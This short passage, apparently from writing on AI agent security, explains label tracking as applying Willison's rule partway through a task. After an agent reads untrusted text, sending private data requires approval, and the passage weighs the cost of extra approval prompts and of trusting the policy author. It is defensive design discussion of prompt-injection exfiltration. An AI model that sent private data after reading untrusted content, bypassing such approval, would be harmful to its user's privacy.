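Label tracking can be seen as applying Willison's rule during part of a task. The agent may have all three abilities, but once it has read untrusted text, it can no longer send private data without approval. This makes the email assistant possible, though its user has to answer more approval requests and trust whoever wrote the policy.
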